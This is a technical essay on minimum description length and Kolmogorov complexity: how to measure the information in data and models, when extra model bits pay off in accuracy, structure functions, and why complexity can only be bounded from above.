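The length of one network depends partly on who trained it and how well. Finzi and colleagues define a quantity that belongs to the data instead. Among all programs P that can both generate data and calculate probabilities within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the average length of a two-part code for the data X, with |P| as the length of the model. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable.

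Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign both sides equal probability. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. The time limit matters for data that only look random, such as the output of a cryptographic random-number generator. A short program produces this output, but no fast program can predict it without the secret seed, so to an observer with limited time it is as random as coin tosses.

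Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks. A network with N weights trained on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations to train, and applying it to a dataset of 𝒟 tokens takes another 2N𝒟. They train networks of many sizes, estimate each network's description length with a prequential or requential code, and keep the network with the shortest two-part total within the time limit.

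The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one because it in effect counts the student's distance from the finished network at every step, whereas a requential teacher can stay just ahead of the student. The two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order, especially datasets of the same kind. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, since the requential one takes 2 to 10 times as long.

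Web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less and small images had the least, when measured on 5 billion tokens of each with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

For larger datasets, they extrapolate from published formulas for how the loss falls with more data. If computing power is unlimited, the prequential estimate approaches

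β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β),

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls. For a trillion tokens of text, their constants (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion) give about 62 billion nats, or 90 billion bits. That is about 3% of the two-part total. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, the same formula gives about 5 billion bits. Since these are prequential estimates, a requential code would probably give lower figures.

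### The training-script objection

An objection to all these numbers is that a training program, its random seed and its data reproduce a network's weights exactly, if the computer repeats every operation in the same way. If the program has 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, then for anyone who already has the data, those bits and the seed completely describe a network that takes 3.2 billion bits to store. On this view, huge networks are simple.

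One answer is that the data count too. A receiver without the data needs either the data or what the network learned from them, and a requential code measures roughly the second. This answer works for a network trained on text or photographs, but not for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess better than any human only by playing against itself. Its training program and the rules of chess are both short, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low even for a receiver who starts with no data. Yet its weights take up megabytes and hold knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces that nobody wrote into the program.

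Finzi and colleagues answer by pointing to the time limit. The short program produces the trained network only after thousands of hours on specialized chips. An observer without that much computing time can't use it as a description and needs a longer program that predicts well sooner. AlphaZero therefore counts as complex for most observers but simple for one with enough computing power.

Finzi and colleagues show such a switch in an experiment with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that turn on or off at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. With a small computing budget, the best two-part code used a network that predicted the final row directly. Its description grew longer as the budget increased and it learned more of the recurring patterns. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through intermediate rows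 did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. They think this network had probably learned the short rule and applied it step by step.

Whether the time limit answers the objection therefore depends on the stated budget. If the budget covers all of AlphaZero's training, the short program is allowed again and the objection stands. Finzi and colleagues expect that for natural data such as text, a much simpler program becomes the better description only at a budget beyond the reach of any real observer.

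Another reply is that someone who wants to know why a network rejected a loan application won't find the reason in its training program, however short that program is. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that a short, simple learning algorithm can produce a highly complicated model. A commenter adds that GPT-3's learning algorithm was also simple and legible, although people regard GPT-3 as inscrutable.

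The objection also applies to readable models. Anyone who has the CORELS algorithm and the data can reproduce the three arrest rules from the instruction "Run CORELS on the Broward County records". If we describe the network by its training script and the rules by their text, the network's description may be shorter, but only because we haven't counted the bits of the data its receiver needs. For a fair comparison, both receivers need the same data, software and computing time.

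## When extra model bits pay for themselves

The two-part code counts a model and its errors in the same unit, so it gives a rule for when a longer model is worth having. Suppose M₂ is longer than M₁ but predicts better. On n cases, their total lengths are

L(M₁) + nℓ₁ and L(M₂) + nℓ₂,

where ℓ is the log loss per case. M₂ gives the shorter total when

L(M₂) − L(M₁) < n(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

A model with extra bits gives a shorter total description only if those bits are fewer than the bits of log loss it saves across all cases. Dividing the extra bits by the average saving per case gives the number of cases at which the two totals are equal.

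Model bits and data bits count equally toward the total description length, but the sender states the model once and uses it on every case. The same gain in accuracy per case therefore justifies more model bits when there are more cases. In the bank's code, adding a condition to a rule takes 5.3 bits. With 10,000 loans, the extra condition shortens the total description if it lowers the log loss by more than about 0.0005 bits per loan. With 500 loans, the reduction has to exceed about 0.01 bits per loan.

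In shadow-price notation, the two-part code sets the multiplier μ equal to n, so up to n extra model bits are justified for each bit they cut from the log loss per case. The number of extra bits needed depends on the available models, and finding it requires the full trade-off curve.

In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) use records of 14 Saturday mornings, each marked as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A decision tree based on the weather classifies all 14 correctly. The tree takes 18.2 bits, and stating that it has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. Writing out the 14 answers takes only 14 bits, so using the tree makes the description longer. If the same pattern had held for 28 mornings, the total with the tree would have been 27.7 bits, just under the 28 for writing out the answers.

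The preferred model can keep growing without limit as the sample size increases. Grünwald describes fitting polynomials to noisy data from an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. Each added term improves the fit a little, and with enough data even a tiny improvement saves more bits than the extra term takes to describe, so the selected degree keeps rising.

### The rule list against a network

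Suppose the bank's 67.5-bit rule list has a log loss of 0.60 bits per loan, and a network with 5,000 eight-bit weights has a log loss of 0.55. For 10,000 loans, the totals are:

| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 67.5 | 6,000 | 6,067.5 |
| Network, stored weights | 40,000 | 5,500 | 45,500 |
| Network, prequential estimate | 300 | 5,500 | 5,800 |

With stored weights, the network takes about 39,900 more bits to describe than the rule list and saves 500 bits on the data, so it would break even near 800,000 loans. If the same network instead took 300 bits under prequential coding, as in the last row, it would need only 232.5 extra bits, break even at about 4,650 loans, and give the shorter total description. Even if the rule list took no bits, the 300-bit network would break even at 6,000 loans.

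The network makes the same predictions in both rows, but with the prequential code, the receiver has to retrain it. The figure of 4,650 loans is rough, because a network trained on that many would have learned less than one trained on 10,000.

Real networks show the same reversal. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ways to encode the labels of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, for a receiver who already has the images. Listing the labels takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with 32-bit weights takes more than 8.6 million bits. Even if the network never made a mistake, it could save only 3.32 bits per label, so the code would need about 2.6 million images to break even. The best prequential code takes 4,100 bits for the labels and the network together. It used a different and slightly more accurate network, but that can't explain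 why it is more than 2,000 times shorter.

A large language model must compress a very large amount of data before it saves more bits than it takes to store the model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Including the weights, at two bytes each, brought the total to 14,008% of the original size.

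They estimated that such models need terabytes of data to be worth their size. The table below applies the break-even rule to four of their networks, assuming that each would compress more text equally well:

| Network | Size of weights | Text shrinks to | Shortest total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 0.006 GB | 17.0% | Under 35 GB |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 11.3% | 35 to 1,100 GB |
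| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 10.2% | 1,100 to 6,600 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 8.3% | Over 6,600 GB |

Going from 1 billion to 7 billion weights adds 12 GB and removes 1.1 percentage points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion adds 126 GB and removes 1.9, so each point takes about six times as many gigabytes.

### Converting error rates into bits

Most published comparisons report accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions, instead of log loss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes/no predictions reported accuracy. Fewer than 5% used log loss.

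A percentage can still be converted into bits by encoding which predictions are wrong. If a model makes k errors on n yes/no cases, the sender states k and then identifies which k cases they are. Quinlan and Rivest's code uses log₂ C(n, k) bits for the second step, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. This is close to nH(k/n), where

H(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

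For 10,000 cases, an error rate of 20% takes about 7,219 bits and a rate of 18% takes about 6,801. The improvement corrects 200 cases and saves about 418 bits, or 2.1 per corrected case. The same two percentage points are worth much less when the model is close to guessing and much more when it is already accurate:

| Error rate | Bits saved on 10,000 cases | Bits per corrected case |
|---|---|---|
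| 50% to 48% | 12 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 18% | 418 | 2.1 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,008 | 5.0 |

Removing an error saves more bits when errors are rare, because each one takes many bits to point to. If half the predictions are wrong, listing the errors takes as many bits as listing the answers, and removing a few errors barely shortens the list.

The improvement saves 418 bits whatever model achieves it, but the extra bits needed to describe the model must be subtracted. In the bank's code, another rule with two conditions takes about 19 bits, so if one such rule achieved the improvement, the net saving would be about 399 bits. If the improvement required the network with stored weights, the bank would use 39,900 bits to save 418.

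### Is one for one the right rate?

Model bits and data bits count equally when the goal is to compress a fixed dataset, but a different weighting may be better for predicting new cases. Quinlan and Rivest tried counting each data bit twice, which allows larger trees. The error rate on new cases fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of their six datasets and barely changed on the other three. They had no theory to justify the extra weight, but suspected that their code used more bits than necessary to describe trees, which would make the trees too small.

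By contrast, Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a theoretical problem in which the two-part code keeps choosing a bad model however much data it has. One model in an infinite list of candidates is wrong on 20% of cases. Each of the others is always right on easy cases and right half the time on hard ones, so if 70% of cases are hard, it is wrong 35% of the time.

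In a sample of 10,000 cases, about 7,000 are hard, and a coin-tosser in the list happens to get all of them right. Stating its position in the list takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no errors to encode. The better model has a very short description, but encoding its 2,000 errors takes about 7,219 bits. The coin-tosser is therefore chosen for its shorter total length, although it will be wrong on 35% of new cases. More data doesn't help, because both lengths grow in proportion to the sample. If slightly more of the cases are hard, the chosen model's error rate can reach about 36%, which is 16 percentage points above the better model's and the widest gap this construction allows.

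The example depends on an unlimited supply of models. The bank's code allows only a finite number of rule lists, so with enough data it would select one of the best. Grünwald and Langford also prove that a different selection rule avoids the problem. It adds a penalty of roughly √(0.35 L(M)/n), plus a small correction, to the error rate. Lower scores are better, and in the example the coin-tosser scores about 0.49 and the better model about 0.22.

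Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, extend the analysis to every relative weighting of model bits and data bits. For each weighting and noise level, they calculate the worst-case error as the amount of data grows without limit. In that worst case, weighting the two equally penalizes long models too little, whereas on half of Quinlan and Rivest's datasets it penalized them too much.

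### Switching features as data accumulate

Ordinary network training doesn't compute a two-part code, but it may still favor the models that give the shortest such code. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* with colored images of handwritten digits. The network had to predict whether each digit was below 5. It could use the digit's shape, its color or a pattern of pixels along the image's edge that they call a watermark.

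They gave each feature a fixed cost and a cost per case:

1. For the fixed cost, they shuffled all the other features across the images, so that only one could help with the prediction. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples and calculated the prequential estimate.
2. For the cost per case, they measured the log loss of the resulting network on new images from the original task.
3. They also included networks trained on fewer images, which have a lower fixed cost and a higher loss.
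4. For each sample size, they predicted that a network would rely on the feature with the lowest total.

In one experiment, color matched the answer 75% of the time and digit shape always matched it. Color is easier to learn, but it leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per image, while reading the digits perfectly leaves none. Networks relied on color when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones.

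In another experiment, 15% of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two groups in which the colors had opposite meanings, so color alone could not predict the label. The watermark identified the group, and color and watermark together predicted every label, but a network had to learn 100 watermark patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more.

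To see which feature a network was using, Marty and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when watermark patterns were added. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

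The prediction depends on how networks learn, because the fixed number of bits for a feature measures how much data a network needs to learn it. The experiments show that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network will use when several are available. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks on simple images with cleanly separated features. In most real data, features overlap and each predicts only part of the answer.

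The watermarks also show that a feature can save more bits than it adds to the model and still be unreliable. They shorten the description of data from the same source, but a network that depends on them will fail on images without them. In this case, more training data made the network less reliable on images from other sources.

### What an error costs

Under the break-even rule, a given accuracy gain justifies extra model bits in proportion to the number of cases in the dataset. A hospital with 500 records would accept at most 500 extra bits to remove one bit of log loss per case, and a hospital with 5 million records would accept up to 5 million, even though a missed cancer does the same harm at both.

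An error count also treats all errors alike. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. In criminal sentencing, maximizing accuracy means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. The code for errors has the same flaw because its length depends on the number of wrong predictions, not the kind of mistake.

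Log loss scores the predicted probabilities, but someone who acts on a prediction also needs a threshold c, such as the 10% chance of default above which a lender rejects a loan. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is compared with the other. Flores and colleagues use a known result that log loss adds up the harm from bad decisions over all thresholds, with weight 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%, so log loss puts the most weight on extreme thresholds, whether or not anyone would use them.

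Suppose the bank earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $900 on each default, which makes 10% the right threshold. Two improvements to its model are possible:

- The model splits borrowers with a 30% chance of default into equal groups at 20% and 40%. This saves 0.035 bits per borrower, but the bank rejects both groups anyway and earns nothing more.
- The model splits borrowers with a 12% chance into equal groups at 8% and 16%. This saves only 0.011 bits per borrower, but the bank can now lend to the safer half. It earns an average of $20 on each of those loans, or $10 for each borrower in the original group.

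If the groups are the same size, the two-part code would allow three times as many model bits for the improvement that earns the bank nothing.

Flores and colleagues propose scores that average only over plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. A bank could use one to compare the rule list with the network on the decisions it makes. But such a score does not equal the number of bits needed to encode the outcomes, so gains in it cannot be traded one for one against model bits. The bank would have to decide how many extra model bits a better decision is worth.

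## The trade-off curve and its slope

The bank needs to know both what a better decision is worth and how many extra model bits the improvement takes. The trade-off curve plots the fewest bits needed to reach each error rate, and the shadow price of accuracy is the steepness of this curve at the bank's current error rate.

For most families of models, the curve is a staircase because models grow in discrete steps (a rule list, for example, grows by at least one condition at a time). Finding the curve means searching through every model. For data with no pattern, however, the curve is smooth and has a simple formula.

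### The price of memorizing noise

Suppose a function gives a yes-or-no answer to each of N inputs, with each answer chosen by a fair coin toss. Sending all the answers to a receiver who already has the list of inputs takes N bits. The model can be shorter if a share D of its answers may be wrong.

To see how much shorter, count the functions that a single model can serve. Its DN errors could fall on any of the inputs, so it comes within error rate D of about 2^(N × H(D)) functions, where H is the binary entropy function, which also gave the length of a list of errors. There are 2^N functions altogether. Covering them all takes at least 2^N / 2^(N × H(D)) models, and picking one model from that many takes

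N(1 − H(D)) bits.

A code with noticeably shorter descriptions would have too few models to cover more than a tiny fraction of the functions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that well-spread models can cover all the functions with not many more than the minimum number needed. The formula therefore holds for nearly all random functions, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of N.

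With 1,024 inputs, the best possible code with a 25% error rate takes about 193 bits. The obvious method, which stores the answers for half of the inputs and answers "yes" for the rest, takes 512 bits. Dividing the inputs into groups of three and storing only the majority answer for each group gives the same error rate on average and takes about 341 bits.

Correcting one more input lowers D by 1/N. Differentiating the formula shows that this adds log₂((1 − D)/D) bits to the model:

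| Error rate | Model bits | Bits to list the errors | Price of correcting one more input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 25% | 193 | 831 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 544 | 480 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 731 | 293 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 941 | 83 | 6.6 |

The model bits and the bits for listing the errors add up to 1,024 in every row. Each correction adds exactly as many bits to the model as it removes from the list, so memorizing noise leaves the total unchanged. The two-part code therefore has the same length for a model that has learned nothing as for one that has stored nearly every answer, and both models are right half the time on new inputs.

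Vereshchagin and Vitányi's results imply that when any program can serve as a model, too, no function needs more extra bits per correction than coin tosses do at the same error rate, apart from logarithmic terms. This is because a model can always include a list of corrections. The bank's network with stored weights needed about 200 extra bits for each loan it corrected, while adding the same corrections to the rule list would take only about 2.1 bits each. But the added corrections would not improve predictions for new borrowers, and the network's improvement might.

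### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a trade-off curve for arbitrary data that allows every possible model. A model in his sense is a finite set of strings that includes the data, such as "all strings of 2,000 digits that end in 1,000 zeros". Its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set, K(S). Once the receiver has the set, log₂|S| bits are enough to pick out the data, where |S| is the number of strings in it. The structure function of data x is

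h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

It gives the fewest bits left unexplained by any model of at most α bits.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, use the example of a random string followed by equally many zeros, such as 1,000 coin tosses and then 1,000 zeros. The set of all 2,000-digit binary strings has a very short description and leaves 2,000 bits unexplained. Adding "that end in 1,000 zeros" lengthens the description by a few bits and leaves only 1,000 bits unexplained. After that, the only way to shrink the set is to spell out the tosses. A model that also fixes the first 100 tosses is 100 bits longer and leaves 900 bits unexplained. The longest model fixes all 1,000 tosses, so it contains only the observed string and leaves no bits unexplained.

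Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that h(α), up to logarithmic terms, is also the lowest total log loss on the data for any predictor of at most α bits. This connects sets of strings to models that predict with probabilities, such as rule lists and networks. A set S can be turned into a predictor by finding the members that match the digits seen so far and using the share that continue with a 1 as the probability of a 1. The losses on the data then add up to log₂|S|. Conversely, if a predictor's total loss on the data is m bits, the strings on which its total loss is at most m form a set with at most 2^m members.

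Two simple arguments limit the shape of the curve:

- Each added model bit removes at least one data bit. List the members of the set in order, cut the list in half and use one bit to say which half contains the data. The total length of the description therefore never has to rise.
- The total can't fall below K(x), the length of the shortest program for the data, because a two-part description is itself a way to produce them.

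The shortest model that brings the total down to K(x) is called the minimal sufficient statistic. In the example, it is the set of strings that end in 1,000 zeros. Vereshchagin and Vitányi regard its length as the amount of meaningful information in the data and the remaining bits as noise. Beyond this point, each extra model bit removes exactly one data bit, as it does at every point for a random function. The total therefore stays the same, so it isn't enough to identify the best model. Vereshchagin and Shen recommend the one with the largest set, because any set can be cut in half but there is no general way to reverse the cut.

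### Every shape occurs

Before the minimal sufficient statistic, the curve can take almost any shape. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that every curve that satisfies the two limits is the structure function of some data, up to logarithmic terms and the number of bits needed to describe the curve.

Half of the proof is a counting argument that applies to any permitted curve. There are about 2^i sets with i-bit descriptions. If the curve leaves t data bits at i model bits, those with at most 2^t members cover at most 2^(i+t) strings. Since the curve falls by at least one data bit per model bit, i + t never exceeds its starting value, which is at most n, the length of the data. If we make each set slightly smaller to allow for overlaps between the counts, the sets together can't cover all 2^n strings. The first string they miss has no model below the curve. The harder half of the proof shows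 that this string also has models close to the curve.

Antistochastic strings have the most extreme curves. Take one with a million digits and a complexity of 300,000 bits. Each model bit up to about 300,000 removes only one data bit, so just before that point about 700,000 bits are still unexplained. A few more model bits then remove all of them, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. A partial model therefore doesn't shorten the total description, although any 300,000 of the digits, with a short hint, are enough to reconstruct the rest.

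The 700,000 bits also measure how badly the earlier models fit. Data fit a set S well if they are typical members of it, meaning that no special feature singles them out in fewer than log₂|S| bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the curve's height above its lower limit of K(x) − α equals the smallest possible departure from typicality at model length α. A very small increase in model length can therefore turn a very poor fit into a perfect one.

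The same thing can happen when we count wrong answers instead of data bits. In one case that Vereshchagin and Vitányi construct, the error rate falls from 1/3 to 1/6 with almost no increase in model length. For a million inputs, this drop happens near 82,000 bits and corrects about 167,000 answers. A model of a random function would need 350,000 bits to reach the same error rate.

For such a function, the number of bits needed to correct each error depends on the error rate. As the error rate approaches 1/3 from above, each correction takes about one bit. Between 1/3 and 1/6 it takes almost none, and below 1/6 it takes 2.3 bits. An analyst who measured this number at an error rate of 35% would expect further improvement to require a much longer description, and might stop just before the number drops at 1/3.

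It is less clear how often real data behave like this. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that a random process with a short description almost never produces such strings. A sample from any distribution departs from typicality by more than c bits with probability at most 2^(−c). They consider it a philosophical question whether such strings occur in the real world.

Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, studies the probability that a universal computer running a random program outputs data that no simple model fits. If models are probability distributions, this probability roughly halves with each extra bit the model is allowed. If models are sets, it falls more slowly than any function a computer can calculate. The difference arises because a set gives all its members the same code length, whereas a distribution can give them different ones. The exponential rate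 is more relevant here because predictive models use probabilities, and because the two kinds of model give nearly the same curve for data of a known length. The result may not carry over to hospital records and loan files, which are not the output of random programs.

Language models seem to have a smoother curve. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the structure function as a lower limit on the loss that models of each size can reach. They trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger models learned progressively rarer ones. A rare fact takes about as many bits to store as a common one but improves fewer predictions, so the number of bits needed for each further gain in accuracy should rise steadily. However,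 they measured model size in parameters rather than bits, and they deliberately gave the data this range of frequencies.

The curve also changes if we allow only some models, such as readable ones. *Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) studies sets whose members a group of symmetries can turn into one another. For some strings, a very short model can separate the structure from the noise if any set is allowed, but models based on linear symmetries must be nearly as long as the string's shortest program to do so. Banerjee notes that a failed search for symmetric models shows that the data have little symmetric structure, not that they are random. Likewise, if rule lists need many extra bits to become more accurate, the reason may be the language of rules rather than the data. The one-for-one limit doesn't hold for the bank's rule lists, because two borrowers with the same features always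 get the same prediction. If only one of them repays, no number of extra conditions will separate them.

### Why a fixed multiplier skips models

A common way to explore a trade-off curve is to choose a multiplier μ, find the model with the lowest value of model bits + μ × errors, and repeat for other values of μ. This finds the whole curve if it is convex, meaning that each further correction takes at least as many bits as the one before. On other curves, it misses models. Suppose these three are the best available at their lengths:

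| Model | Model bits | Errors | Score at μ = 0.5 | Score at μ = 1 | Score at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 |
| B | 200 | 250 | 325 | 450 | 950 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 350 | 400 | 600 |

Going from A to B takes 100 bits and corrects 50 errors, so B scores better than A only if μ is above 2. Going from B to C takes another 100 bits and corrects 150 errors, so B scores better than C only if μ is below ⅔. No value of μ satisfies both conditions, so the choice changes directly from A to C as μ rises past 1.

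If the bank values every correction at the same number of bits, it can skip B, since A or C is always better. But if the loan officers can follow a model of at most 200 bits, B is the right choice, and the bank won't find it with any multiplier. CORELS uses such a multiplier, so someone who tries every value can still miss the best rule list of a given length.

*The Lack of Convexity of the Relevance-Compression Function* (2022) describes the same failure in a problem about compressing data into a few classes. It reports a branch of solutions to the fixed-constraint problem that do not solve the multiplier version.

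One remedy is to limit one quantity and minimize the other, as *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) does for a trade-off in engineering design. With a limit of 250 errors, this method selects B. *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) instead minimizes the larger of two weighted quantities. If we divide model bits by 200 and errors by 250, the larger figure is 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.5 for C, so this method also selects B.

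Straight stretches of a curve also cause trouble, because no multiplier singles out a point inside them. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies a method that compresses an input while keeping the information needed to predict an answer. If the input fully determines the answer, each bit kept can supply one bit about the answer until nothing remains to be predicted, after which the curve is flat. Nearly every multiplier selects the corner where the two straight parts meet. At the one value that matches the slope, all the points on the sloping part tie.

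The structure function has a straight stretch of this kind beyond the minimal sufficient statistic. On that stretch, the model that memorizes everything scores lowest if data bits count slightly more than model bits, and the minimal sufficient statistic scores lowest if they count slightly less. A small change in the weighting can therefore add thousands of bits of noise to the chosen model.

### Tracing a curve with a real compressor

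No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, used compressed file size instead. They kept a pool of candidate versions of an image or text, altered and recombined them at random, and tended to discard candidates that others beat on both compressed size and number of errors. Because the search doesn't use a multiplier to combine size and errors into a weighted sum, it can also find models that minimizing such a sum would miss.

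One test used a 64-by-64 black-and-white picture of a cross with 377 of its 4,096 pixels flipped at random. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The search found a 260-bit version that differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. This version also had the shortest total description when the bits for listing the flipped pixels were included, so it could have been identified without knowing the original. A simple filter that flipped any pixel unlike most of its neighbors left 40 errors.

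In theory, the total should stay level beyond the minimal sufficient statistic, but it rose from about 2,100 bits for the 260-bit version to 3,179 for the noisy picture. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute the rise to the compressor, which needed 2,736 bits for a pattern of noise that a plain list of positions could describe in 1,810. Between the two versions, removing one data bit took about 1.6 model bits instead of one. This inefficiency makes the boundary between structure and noise easier to see, because memorizing noise lengthens the total. It can also lead to models that are too simple. On a noisy picture of a mouse, the version with the shortest total description had lost some visible structure, and a longer version was closer to the original.

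The choice of compressor also affected which details were kept. At low bit counts, the mouse became a set of rectangular patches, because the compressor handled rectangles better than round shapes. De Rooij and Vitányi see no real reason why a circle should count as more complex than a rectangle.

The receiver's background knowledge mattered even more in a test with a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The clean passage took 3,344 bits on its own but only 1,746 for a receiver who had the rest of the first two chapters. With those chapters as background, the search reduced 68 random typing errors to 46. Some of its changes produced the wrong English word, such as "yearned" where Wilde wrote "learned", because the compressor could not use meaning to choose between two plausible words.

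These curves took days or weeks to compute, even though the files compress to less than 20,000 bits, far smaller than most neural networks. The curves are upper limits, since a better compressor or a longer search might find shorter descriptions. An upper limit on a curve does not limit its slope, so the extra description length measured for a gain in accuracy can be too high or too low. For the noisy mouse, the total description length rose beyond the minimal sufficient statistic and then fell again. De Rooij and Vitányi suspect that they stopped the search too soon and that the bump might have disappeared after a few more years.

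## What can be proved about short explanations, and what cannot be computed

De Rooij and Vitányi could find only upper limits for their curves. A better compressor would still have given only upper limits, because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. Two recent papers use this measure to argue that short, faithful explanations of complex AI systems are impossible. How much they prove depends partly on what can be shown with Kolmogorov complexity.

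### How much the choice of language matters

The invariance theorem limits how far the choice of computer can change an object's complexity. For any two universal computers U and V of the usual kind, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The theorem holds because U can run V's programs with an interpreter, a program that imitates V. Putting the interpreter before V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so U needs at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The theorem requires computers that use programs efficiently. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a universal computer that only runs programs written out twice. On that computer every complexity doubles, so no constant bounds the difference.

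For large objects the constant hardly matters. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Kolmogorov thought that all reasonable choices would give the text of *War and Peace* practically the same complexity. Short models are different. Suppose language A has a built-in command for the bank's rule lists, language B has one for linear models, and each needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the other's models. If no shorter programs exist, the lengths in bits are:

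| Model | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 67.5 | 1,067.5 |
| Linear model with three features | 1,041 | 41 |

The rule list is simpler than the linear model in language A but more complex in language B. Changing the language can shift each length by up to c, so the shorter model is sure to stay shorter only if the lengths differ by more than 2c, which is 2,000 bits here. There is no general limit on c, because a language could have a one-bit command for a particular billion-bit network, and its interpreter would then have to contain that network.

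A popular method estimates the complexity of very short strings by running many small computers and counting how often each string appears. The theorem that connects these frequencies to complexity is only accurate to within a constant, which Vitányi criticizes the method for ignoring. He puts the constant at well over 100 bits, while the complexities estimated this way are below about 20 bits.

### Why only upper bounds are available

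The notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a short proof that no program can calculate the complexity of every string. Suppose a program P could. We could then write a program V that goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than V's length. But V printed that string, so the string's complexity is at most V's length. This is a contradiction, so P can't exist.

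Complexity can still be approximated from above. Vitányi describes a procedure that runs every program up to a certain length for a limited number of steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string. With more steps, the recorded length falls and eventually reaches the true value. Nobody can tell in general when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might print the string later.

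The size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it is also an upper bound on the file's complexity. This bound can be very loose. An ordinary compressor needs about 3.3 million bits for the first million decimal digits of π, but a program of a few thousand bits can calculate them. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain few hidden constructions of this kind, so that a good compressor comes close to the true complexity. This assumption may be reasonable for photographs or text, but compressing the data harder can't confirm it.

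Lower bounds are much harder to prove. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that for every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* puts L at roughly the complexity of the system itself plus a constant.

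The argument resembles the proof about P and V. A program could search all the system's proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, and then print that string. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the rules, the number L and some fixed instructions. If L is larger than the combined length of these in bits, the program describes the string in fewer than L bits, which contradicts the proof.

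Nearly every long string, such as a typical record of many coin tosses, has no program much shorter than itself. But this can't be proved for a particular long string. By Chaitin's theorem, any consistent formal system has a limit L, and the system cannot prove that a particular string needs a program longer than L bits. If L is 10,000, the system cannot prove that a particular network needs more than 10,000 bits, even if it needs billions.

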